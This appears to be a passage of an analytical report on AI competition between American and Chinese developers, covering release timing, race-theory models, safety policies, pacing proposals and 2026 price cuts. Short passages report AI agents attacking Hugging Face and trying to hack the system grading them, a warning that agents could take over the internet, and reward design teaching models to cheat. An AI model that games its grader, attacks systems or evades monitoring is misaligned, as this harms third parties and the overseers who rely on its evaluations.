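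K3 does not explain the American open-weight models of that summer either. Thinking Machines, an American startup, released one, Inkling, at about the same time as K3, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. The releases were too close together for Inkling to have been a response to K3, although earlier Chinese models may have influenced the decision to make it open.

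The quickest visible change came from Alibaba, another Chinese company, which unveiled a preview of Qwen3.8-Max on 19 July, three days after K3. It soon hinted that it would publish the weights, as it promised to do in August. As with OpenAI in 2025, the launch must already have been in preparation, but the decision to publish the weights could have come late. Alibaba has also invested in Moonshot, so the two are not simply rivals.

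Competition among Chinese developers seems to have shortened their release cycles before K3 appeared. Chen dates the change to GLM-5.2's debut in June and reports that MiniMax was planning a 2.7-trillion-parameter model for as early as the third quarter. Each company has to keep up with several domestic rivals, much as OpenAI has to keep up with Anthropic and Google.

A foreign model could also affect American release dates by influencing government policy. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, suggested that K3 and other open-weight models might lead officials to question whether to slow OpenAI and Anthropic down by reviewing their models before release. If officials shortened those reviews, American models would come out sooner even if their developers did not change their plans.

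### Reactions to American rivals

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and about two weeks later Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. According to internal memos described by Asianet Newsable, OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools, health agents and an assistant called Pulse to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. Teams also joined daily calls, and managers encouraged temporary transfers.

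GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3. The Verge had reported that OpenAI planned to release it later that month but brought it forward because of competition. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that OpenAI's code red had helped with the model but was not the reason it came out that week. If The Verge was right, competition moved the release by a couple of weeks, which is about as far as a company can bring forward a model that is nearly ready.

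Still, the memos are stronger evidence than anything from the R1 or K3 episodes. They show OpenAI giving up other work, some of it meant to bring in revenue, because a rival had released a better product. Altman did not mention giving up other work in his post about R1, nor did Brockman in his interview about K3. Google was also more likely to draw users away from ChatGPT, since it could put Gemini in front of people who already used its search engine and phones.

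OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering a release to counter it. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 about three weeks after Astra. Business Today noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the world's AI developers to slow the release of new capabilities. The Reuters report makes this stronger evidence of a response to a rival than the case of Opus 5 and K3, where the only evidence is the release dates. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic was also preparing to go public and had reason to release a strong product first.

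On 28 September, within days of Opus 5.5's release, OpenAI instead dropped a planned upgrade called GPT-6.1 Astra. CityNews reported in *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*, the model frequently ignored instructions. A month later, Mowshowitz still considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available and expected it to remain so at least until GPT-6.2 Astra, which was out by mid-November. OpenAI thus accepted weeks in second place during a price war rather than release a model it did not trust.

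The day after dropping the planned upgrade, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-range model at a fifth of Astra's price, at its annual developer conference. The conference date must have been set well in advance, and it explains the timing at least as well as anything Anthropic did.

### Release intervals since 2023

If competition had steadily sped up releases, the intervals between major models should have shrunk. The table counts only new generations, meaning models with a new whole number in their name. It covers OpenAI and Anthropic up to September 2026 and Google up to November 2025. The recent dates are from OpenAI and Anthropic's *Release Notes*, and the earliest Claude dates are from an unofficial list, ScriptByAI's *Anthropic Claude timeline*.

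| Developer | Model | Release | Months since the previous generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 28.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 12.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude | 14 March 2023 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | 11 July 2023 | 3.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 | 4 March 2024 | 7.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 22 May 2025 | 14.6 |
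| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12.6 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 | 6 December 2023 | – |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 | 11 December 2024 | 12.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3 | 18 November 2025 | 11.2 |

OpenAI's interval between model generations fell by more than half, Anthropic's grew from four months to over a year, and Google's hardly changed. By 2026, each company took about a year to release a new generation. The table shows no distinct change around January 2025, when R1 appeared.

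Anthropic's smaller updates, by contrast, have become more frequent. It used two intermediate version numbers between Claude 3 and Claude 4 (3.5 and 3.7), and five between Claude 4 and Fable 5, a slightly shorter period (4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8). OpenAI launched general-purpose models on 9 July, 3 September, 22 September, 29 September and 26 October 2026, at intervals of 56, 19, 7 and 27 days. Google's cheaper Flash line was at version 3.5 in late June, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), and had reached 3.7 by 27 August, when Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* listed it as the default for a security tool.

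Whether releases have sped up therefore depends on which models are counted, and version numbers are an imperfect guide because companies choose them. OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but in that time it released o1 and o3, which were larger advances than many models that received a new number. Four of OpenAI's five launches in that list came within eight weeks, and three of those four were smaller or cheaper models than Astra. Counting all five equally measures how quickly a company adds models to its range as well as how quickly it advances.

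Updates have become more frequent at the same time as Chinese competition has grown stronger, but other things have changed too. Reinforcement learning lets developers improve a model substantially without repeating pre-training, so they have more versions worth releasing. They also have far more computing power than in 2023, and many more paying customers who want each improvement as soon as it is ready. Chinese developers learned the same methods at about the same time. That alone could have made releases more frequent in both countries, even if every company had ignored its rivals.

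Release dates also don't show when the company had planned to release the model, which would be the most useful thing to know. A model launched the week after a rival's may have been on schedule, and one launched months later may still have been ahead of schedule. Companies seldom publish their plans, but Altman said when OpenAI planned to release o3-mini a month before R1 appeared, and the company released it on schedule.

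## Effects on safety testing and on proposals to slow development

A developer that releases a model sooner has less time to test it. In theoretical models, rivals can each cut safety work even though all would be better off taking more care. The reported cases of hurried testing, though, point to competition among American companies, and developers' safety policies mention competitors but don't specify their location. China has mattered more in the argument over whether the whole industry should slow down. President Trump cites Chinese competition as his reason not to slow down, and the American executives who favour a slowdown want to keep their lead over China during it.

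### Models of a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the basic argument in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. An unsafe AI is a disaster, which everyone values at 0. A team values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between them.

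Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). It holds back as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, so the most safety the leader can afford is

s = Δ ÷ e (or 1, if the lead is larger than e)

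In this model, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level. Extra teams can increase the danger, partly because they tend to shrink the lead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit the model with first formalising the "race to the bottom". They also point to its less obvious result that knowing more about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely.

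The formula also helps to compare foreign and domestic rivals. A leader with several followers has to deter each of them, so the follower with the smallest Δ ÷ e sets the limit. If an American leader were one month ahead of an American rival and seven months ahead of a Chinese developer, the Chinese developer would constrain it more only if that developer's enmity towards the leader were over seven times the American rival's.

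Armstrong's teams choose once and can't react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research, rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. When the more capable firm is above the threshold by a distance D, a disaster can end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, is

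λ = 0 if D ≤ 0, and λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0

where φ never falls as D grows. Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A₁ facing a rival with capability A₂ earns

profit = e^(αA₁ − βA₂), with α > β > 0

If both firms advance together, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, while a firm that advances alone gains at the higher rate α. Starting from the threshold, both firms prefer keeping pace with safety to racing forever if the effective hazard of racing is at least (1 − g)(α − β). With g = 0.5, α = 0.4 and β = 0.3, this minimum is 5% per unit of time. But the larger gain from pulling ahead alone could still tempt each firm, so they might not keep pace with safety even if both prefer it.

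Of the two strategies, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, and only pacing is when the hazard is high. In an equilibrium, neither firm gains by changing its own plan. At hazard levels in between, both strategies are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research favours pacing, but the racing equilibrium remains even when research advances almost as fast as the firms can race.

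Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up, while the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold and waits. A Chinese developer racing to catch up would therefore not break the arrangement, but one that kept racing after catching up might. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may apply to competition between the US and China.

They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong's result about information seems to contradict this because it applies to a race with one decision, where a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting its own safety. In a continuing race, a firm can use the same knowledge to respond when a rival stops cooperating.

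### How much of the speed comes from competition

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster three competing companies develop AI than they would under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate the engineering of AI and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes a fixed share of its compute, x, to research on capabilities. The hazard each month is

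λ = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, k is the danger of training a stronger one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows with time. The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

The companies have three reasons to hurry. They discount later income by 0.25% a month, so even a company with no rivals would delay only if each month reduced H by at least 0.0025. With three companies, each bears only a third of the hazard it adds, which triples that threshold to 0.0075. Delay also lowers a company's chance of winning the commercial prize. At full racing speed, another month of delay would reduce H by 0.083, yet the companies still refuse it, so competition for the prize must account for the remaining 0.075 or so.

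In this model, racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule they take 69 months, and the probability is 4.1%. The gap between the two probabilities comes from the contest and from companies bearing only a third of the hazard. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest's share is 65%, because bearing only a third of the hazard also makes winning more attractive. If racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead, the contest's share is 69% when it is removed first and 44% when averaged over both orders.

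These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research. The strength of the contest is whatever makes them choose that share, so the contest accounts for everything that the other two reasons leave unexplained. The common rule is also more drastic than it sounds. In the model, the number of months to the end of the period, T, follows from

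2^(T ÷ 12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5 ÷ x)

Cutting research from 50% to 25% of compute delays the finish only from 18 months to 22, because the companies' compute doubles every six months. To delay it to 69 months, they would have to cut research to about 0.06% of compute, which at first would be close to stopping research.

The three companies in the model could all be American, so a dangerous race can arise without foreign rivals. Foreign rivals could still make it worse, because in the model each company races harder when there are more companies. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. But real open-weight releases come late and leave much of the research private.

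### An experiment with paired players

Evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round, so players could not plan for the last one.

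The data supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The findings about competition come from later, exploratory analysis. A player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had 80–90% higher odds of choosing Unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The effect of falling behind was less certain. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant when the analysis controlled for the player's first choice (p = 0.048), and not significant without that control (p = 0.11). The estimated effect reversed if the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe. The evidence that players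 copied their opponents is stronger than the evidence for the effect of falling behind, which is the subject of the paper's title.

The experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every pair competed under the same rules and no group played without a rival. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt others too. Unlike companies, the players had no safety staff, regulators or reputation to consider.

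### Testing time and safety policies

The best-known reports of shorter testing concern OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers were getting only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed competition, and the newspaper named Meta, Google and xAI, all American companies, as rivals. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient, which could explain part of the change. DeepSeek's R1 may have added to the pressure by 2025, but GPT-4o launched eight months before R1.

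OpenAI and Anthropic both take competitors' actions into account in their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, that allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

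Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training stronger models if it could not make them safe in time. Time magazine reported that the new policy promised a delay only if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

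None of these policies distinguishes between foreign and domestic competitors. A Chinese open-weight model could trigger the 2025 clause as easily as an American closed one, perhaps more easily, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards. But in September 2026 Sam Altman wrote specifically that no amount of "American competitive pressure" should justify recklessness, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He also said that policies like these had concentrated on releasing finished models and paid too little attention to how companies develop them. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a system is safe enough, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

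Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its gains. Companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how often Anthropic has chosen safety over speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) makes the stronger claim that the company has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

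In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work. The pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and OpenAI did not know whether rival developers followed comparable standards. Later that month it dropped its planned Astra upgrade. Competition did not prevent either decision, though it may have made such measures rarer or shorter. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown.

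### The June restrictions

The US government has delayed American models more abruptly than any company has. In June 2026 the White House banned Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a couple of weeks. Its stated concern was that users could get around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). The US has no safety law specific to AI, so the White House addressed this concern with export-control law, which Washington normally uses against foreign rivals.

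Trump also signed an executive order that month encouraging developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days. Even 30 days would be a noticeable part of a seven-month lead, but companies could choose whether to give early access.

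### The September debate on pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (12 September 2026) called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. He was concerned that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the system that graded the agents. He worried that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed first giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to AI companies, then setting limits on AI progress among democratic countries, and finally seeking agreements with authoritarian governments.

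The essay proposed a series of agreements with China, some harder to reach than others. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the easiest would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. Amodei argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice little strategic advantage, but he did not want the slowdown to let China overtake the US. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also backed chip export controls, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation.

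Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call within days. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that a company worried about its unreleased models could slow down without anyone else's permission. He suspected Anthropic of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors. Trump called the fears a hoax and, according to Garekar, told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins."

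The Chinese state newspaper Global Times was also hostile, describing the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global rule-making (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Chinese suspicion is unsurprising, since Amodei was asking Beijing to cooperate on safety while asking Washington to restrict China's access to chips.

On 29 September the White House announced its Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Trump called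 the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not specify a common auditor or a single testing method.

The accord also sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model the race continues as fast as before, although audits could reduce the risk at any given speed. No Chinese company signed. Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Still, the White House had taken steps during Xi's state visit to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

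### Limits on speed and capability

On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published new proposals within hours of each other. Amodei wanted a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. He again rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

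Amodei proposed that the law require companies to wait 60–90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. According to Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum in Amodei's proposal. This fits Gan's finding that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

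Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and raise those limits as safeguards improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they saw common standards as a way to be cautious without falling behind rivals, whom they did not name. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* says they treated commercial competition and national interests as separate considerations, which suggests that they were not thinking only of China.

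Their main yardstick would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next in a text, then

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. He argues that this score has tracked AI's underlying progress better than tests that models soon master.

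Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of OpenAI's own models, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
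| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the far more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure. A limit on pre-training might push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. He preferred to combine capability tests, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, embedded auditors, and a wait before developers use new models internally.

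His objection matters for foreign competition too. A developer behind the frontier could stay under a perplexity limit for months while catching up through reinforcement learning or distillation. The limit would therefore restrain the American leaders first, even if Chinese companies had agreed to it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

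### Would slowing down give China the lead?

A single short delay would use up only part of the American lead. If Chinese developers kept their pace and gained nothing by copying, Anthropic's 14-day wait would use up about 7% of a seven-month lead, and its six-week delay about 20%. But a law requiring a 90-day wait would apply to every generation of models. If each wait held up progress by the full 90 days, American developers would lose a seven-month lead within three generations, or about three years at their recent pace. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because they could do other research while they waited.

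A seven-month lead is much shorter than the slowdown under Gan's common rule. At racing speed, each month of delay in that model reduces the cumulative hazard by at most 0.083, so using the whole lead would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 55% at best. Lowering it to 4.1% takes 51 extra months, which American developers could take without falling behind only if Chinese developers also slowed down.

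In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) rejects the argument that countries must give up safety rules to stay ahead. He identifies three assumptions behind it: that a lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that a lead gained by deregulating makes a country safer. He disputes the first by citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That figure overstates how much Chinese models have caught up, since they have stayed roughly the same number of months behind. A seven-month lead can also last for years if the leader keeps renewing it.

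His second objection relies largely on studies of environmental regulation, and OpenAI's account of its September pause suggests that caution does have some drawbacks for AI developers. His third objection is more persuasive. If developers can't reliably control their models, as the Hugging Face attack suggests, the first to build a stronger one could harm itself as well as everyone else.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without fully demonstrating it. Military dominance also depends on manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances, so a slightly better model would not guarantee it. This objection is weaker if recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into a large one.

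Roussel and colleagues go further and argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve each country's own interests. In their model, two states choose whether to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause, with none. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. A simplified case shows how the argument works. Suppose the two states are level, so each has an even chance of winning if both pause, while a state that races alone is certain to finish first. Pausing is then worth 1 − W ÷ 2, and racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing is better if

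C > W ÷ 0.3 − 1

If the winner takes everything (W = 1), a catastrophe must be at least 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good. If W is 0.7, it need only be 1.3 times as bad. Many people would rate losing control of AI as far worse than either threshold, but only the governments' own estimates count. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, which implies a W close to 1.

The full model has four possible outcomes. In the first, both states fear catastrophe enough to pause. In the second, both fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, so they race. In the third, both would prefer a joint pause, but neither trusts the other to keep to it. In the fourth, the leader pauses while the other state races to overtake it.

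The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* places Amodei's essay in the fourth case and argues that greater fear of catastrophe in Beijing would stop the laggard from racing, while chip controls would not. This understates the effect of the controls, because the model also includes the gap between the two states, and a laggard with no chance of overtaking has little reason to take the risk. But controls could make Beijing less willing to believe that a joint pause was sincere.

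Even if two governments wanted to slow down, each would need to check that the other was doing so. The same article contrasts Amodei's speed limit with the Cold War treaties he cites as a precedent. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

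## Price competition and the computing needed to run models

OpenAI and Anthropic cut the prices of most of their models between July and November 2026, in one case by 80%. Chinese competition probably explains much of the fall in the price of small models, while the two companies seem to have priced their larger models mainly against each other. Customers use more tokens when prices fall. Whether they need more computing in total depends on how much their usage grows and how much computing each token takes. Some of the extra work runs on chips that neither company uses.

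### What a price cut does to revenue and compute

Two relations connect prices to chips:

revenue = price × tokens

compute = tokens × compute per token

Suppose usage varies as price to the power −e, where e is the price elasticity, a measure of how strongly customers respond to price. An 80% cut reduces the price to a fifth of its old level, so usage rises by a factor of 5^e. At e = 1, usage rises fivefold and revenue stays the same. The table shows each quantity as a multiple of its level before the cut.

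| e | Tokens | Revenue | Compute, if each token needs as much as before | Compute, if each token needs 30% less | Compute, if each token needs 80% less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 11.2 | 2.2 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 2.2 |

The 30% figure comes from OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). OpenAI had its GPT-5.6 Sol model rewrite some of the software that runs on its chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol also ran experiments that made token generation over 15% more efficient. If the two gains are separate, each token needs about 30% less compute (0.8 ÷ 1.15 = 0.70).

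If compute per token falls by the same proportion as the price, total compute changes by the same proportion as revenue, so it shrinks when the price elasticity of demand (e) is below 1. If a company instead accepts lower profits to fund the price cut, compute per token stays the same, and the company will need more chips at any elasticity above zero.

Demand for a single company's models is usually more elastic than demand across the whole market, because some of the usage a company gains when it cuts prices comes from rivals. That usage raises the company's own demand for chips but may add little to total demand.

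### The price cuts of 2026

Prices fell first in China. DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75% in late May, and Tencent's cloud service halved the price of a MiniMax model in June, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026). An industry insider told the newspaper that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity used to generate the tokens. Rob Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese providers were putting market share ahead of profit. American developers were therefore competing with prices that Chinese companies had set largely to compete with one another.

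The table lists prices in dollars per million tokens. Most come from the timeline in Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. The price of GLM-5.2 is from The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, and the price of Fable 5.2 is from HeadTopics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*.

| Date (2026) | Release or change | Input / output price |
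| --- | --- | --- |
| April | DeepSeek releases V4 Flash | $0.14 / $0.28 |
| June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | Output $4.40 |
| 26 June | OpenAI announces GPT-5.6 Sol (large) and Luna (small) | Sol $5 / $30, Luna $1 / $6 |
| 30 June | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5 at an introductory price | $2 / $10 |
| 24 July | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 |
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts Luna by 80% and the mid-range Terra by 20% | Luna $0.20 / $1.20, Terra $2 / $12 |
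| 10 August | Anthropic makes Sonnet 5's introductory price permanent | $2 / $10 |
| 21 August | OpenAI discounts GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 |
| 22 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Sol $2 / $10, Luna $0.10 / $0.50 |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Opus 5.5, 20% cheaper than Opus 5 | $4 / $20 |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2, 20% cheaper than Fable 5.1 | $8 / $40 |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was expensive for a Chinese model. In July, tokens from K3 and GLM-5.2 cost over 11 times as much as DeepSeek's, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). TechCentral.ie reported that K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, costs half as much as Opus 5.5. If that ratio holds for both input and output, K3.1 Pro would cost about $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

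List prices per token can be misleading because models split text into different numbers of tokens. Willison, a programmer who tests new models, pointed out that Sonnet 5 splits the same text into about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5's list price was two-thirds of Sonnet 4.6's $3 / $15, so it was only about 13% cheaper for the same text (⅔ × 1.3 = 0.87). The planned rise to $3 / $15 would have made it about 30% more expensive than Sonnet 4.6.

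Caching matters even more. Coding agents, which use a model to carry out a job in many steps, resend the whole conversation at every step. Developers store the results of processing the earlier text and charge much less for that text when it is sent again. On 1 September Anthropic cut the price of cached text by 75% for Fable 5.1 but did not change the headline prices. Woolf estimates that this made the model 70–75% cheaper to use for coding, but the saving would be that large only if cached text had made up nearly the whole bill. If 97% of tokens are cached, 2.5% are new input and 0.5% are output, the bill falls by about half.

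### Which rivals the cuts answered

OpenAI's July price cut was deepest where Chinese models were strongest. It lowered Luna's price by 80% and left Sol's unchanged, even though Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, had no very cheap model at the time. With the announcement, OpenAI published a chart of quality against cost per task. Woolf notes that Luna, at its old price, would have done worse on this chart than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told investors in September that Luna was now cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models.

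The prices also suggest that the cuts were a response to DeepSeek. In June, Luna cost 13 times V4 Flash's launch price on the blended measure of input and output prices. After the July cut it cost 2.6 times as much, and GPT-6 Luna costs 1.1 times as much.

For larger models, the evidence suggests that price pressure comes more from American competitors than from foreign ones. In June OpenAI was considering drastic price cuts ahead of similar cuts it expected from Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI thought a price war would favour it because it had secured compute at far below current prices.

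Anthropic dropped its planned price increase for Sonnet 5 11 days after OpenAI's July price cut. Anthropic (2026) announced the decision in a note on the model's page and, according to The Stack, gave no reason. The increase to $3 / $15 would have made Sonnet 5 more expensive than OpenAI's Terra. Sonnet 5 stays at $2 / $10, and its output price is lower than Terra's but still more than double that of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, so the decision makes more sense as a response to OpenAI than to Z.ai.

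Both launches happened on 22 September, so neither can have been a reaction to the other, but each company may have expected the other to cut prices. A week later OpenAI halved the price of cached input on GPT-6.1 Sol to 5% of the model's regular input price, the same ratio Anthropic had just set for Opus 5.5. Higgins reported in *Downward momentum on AI prices could be coming* that OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 below Anthropic's models in November, in the week Anthropic listed its shares.

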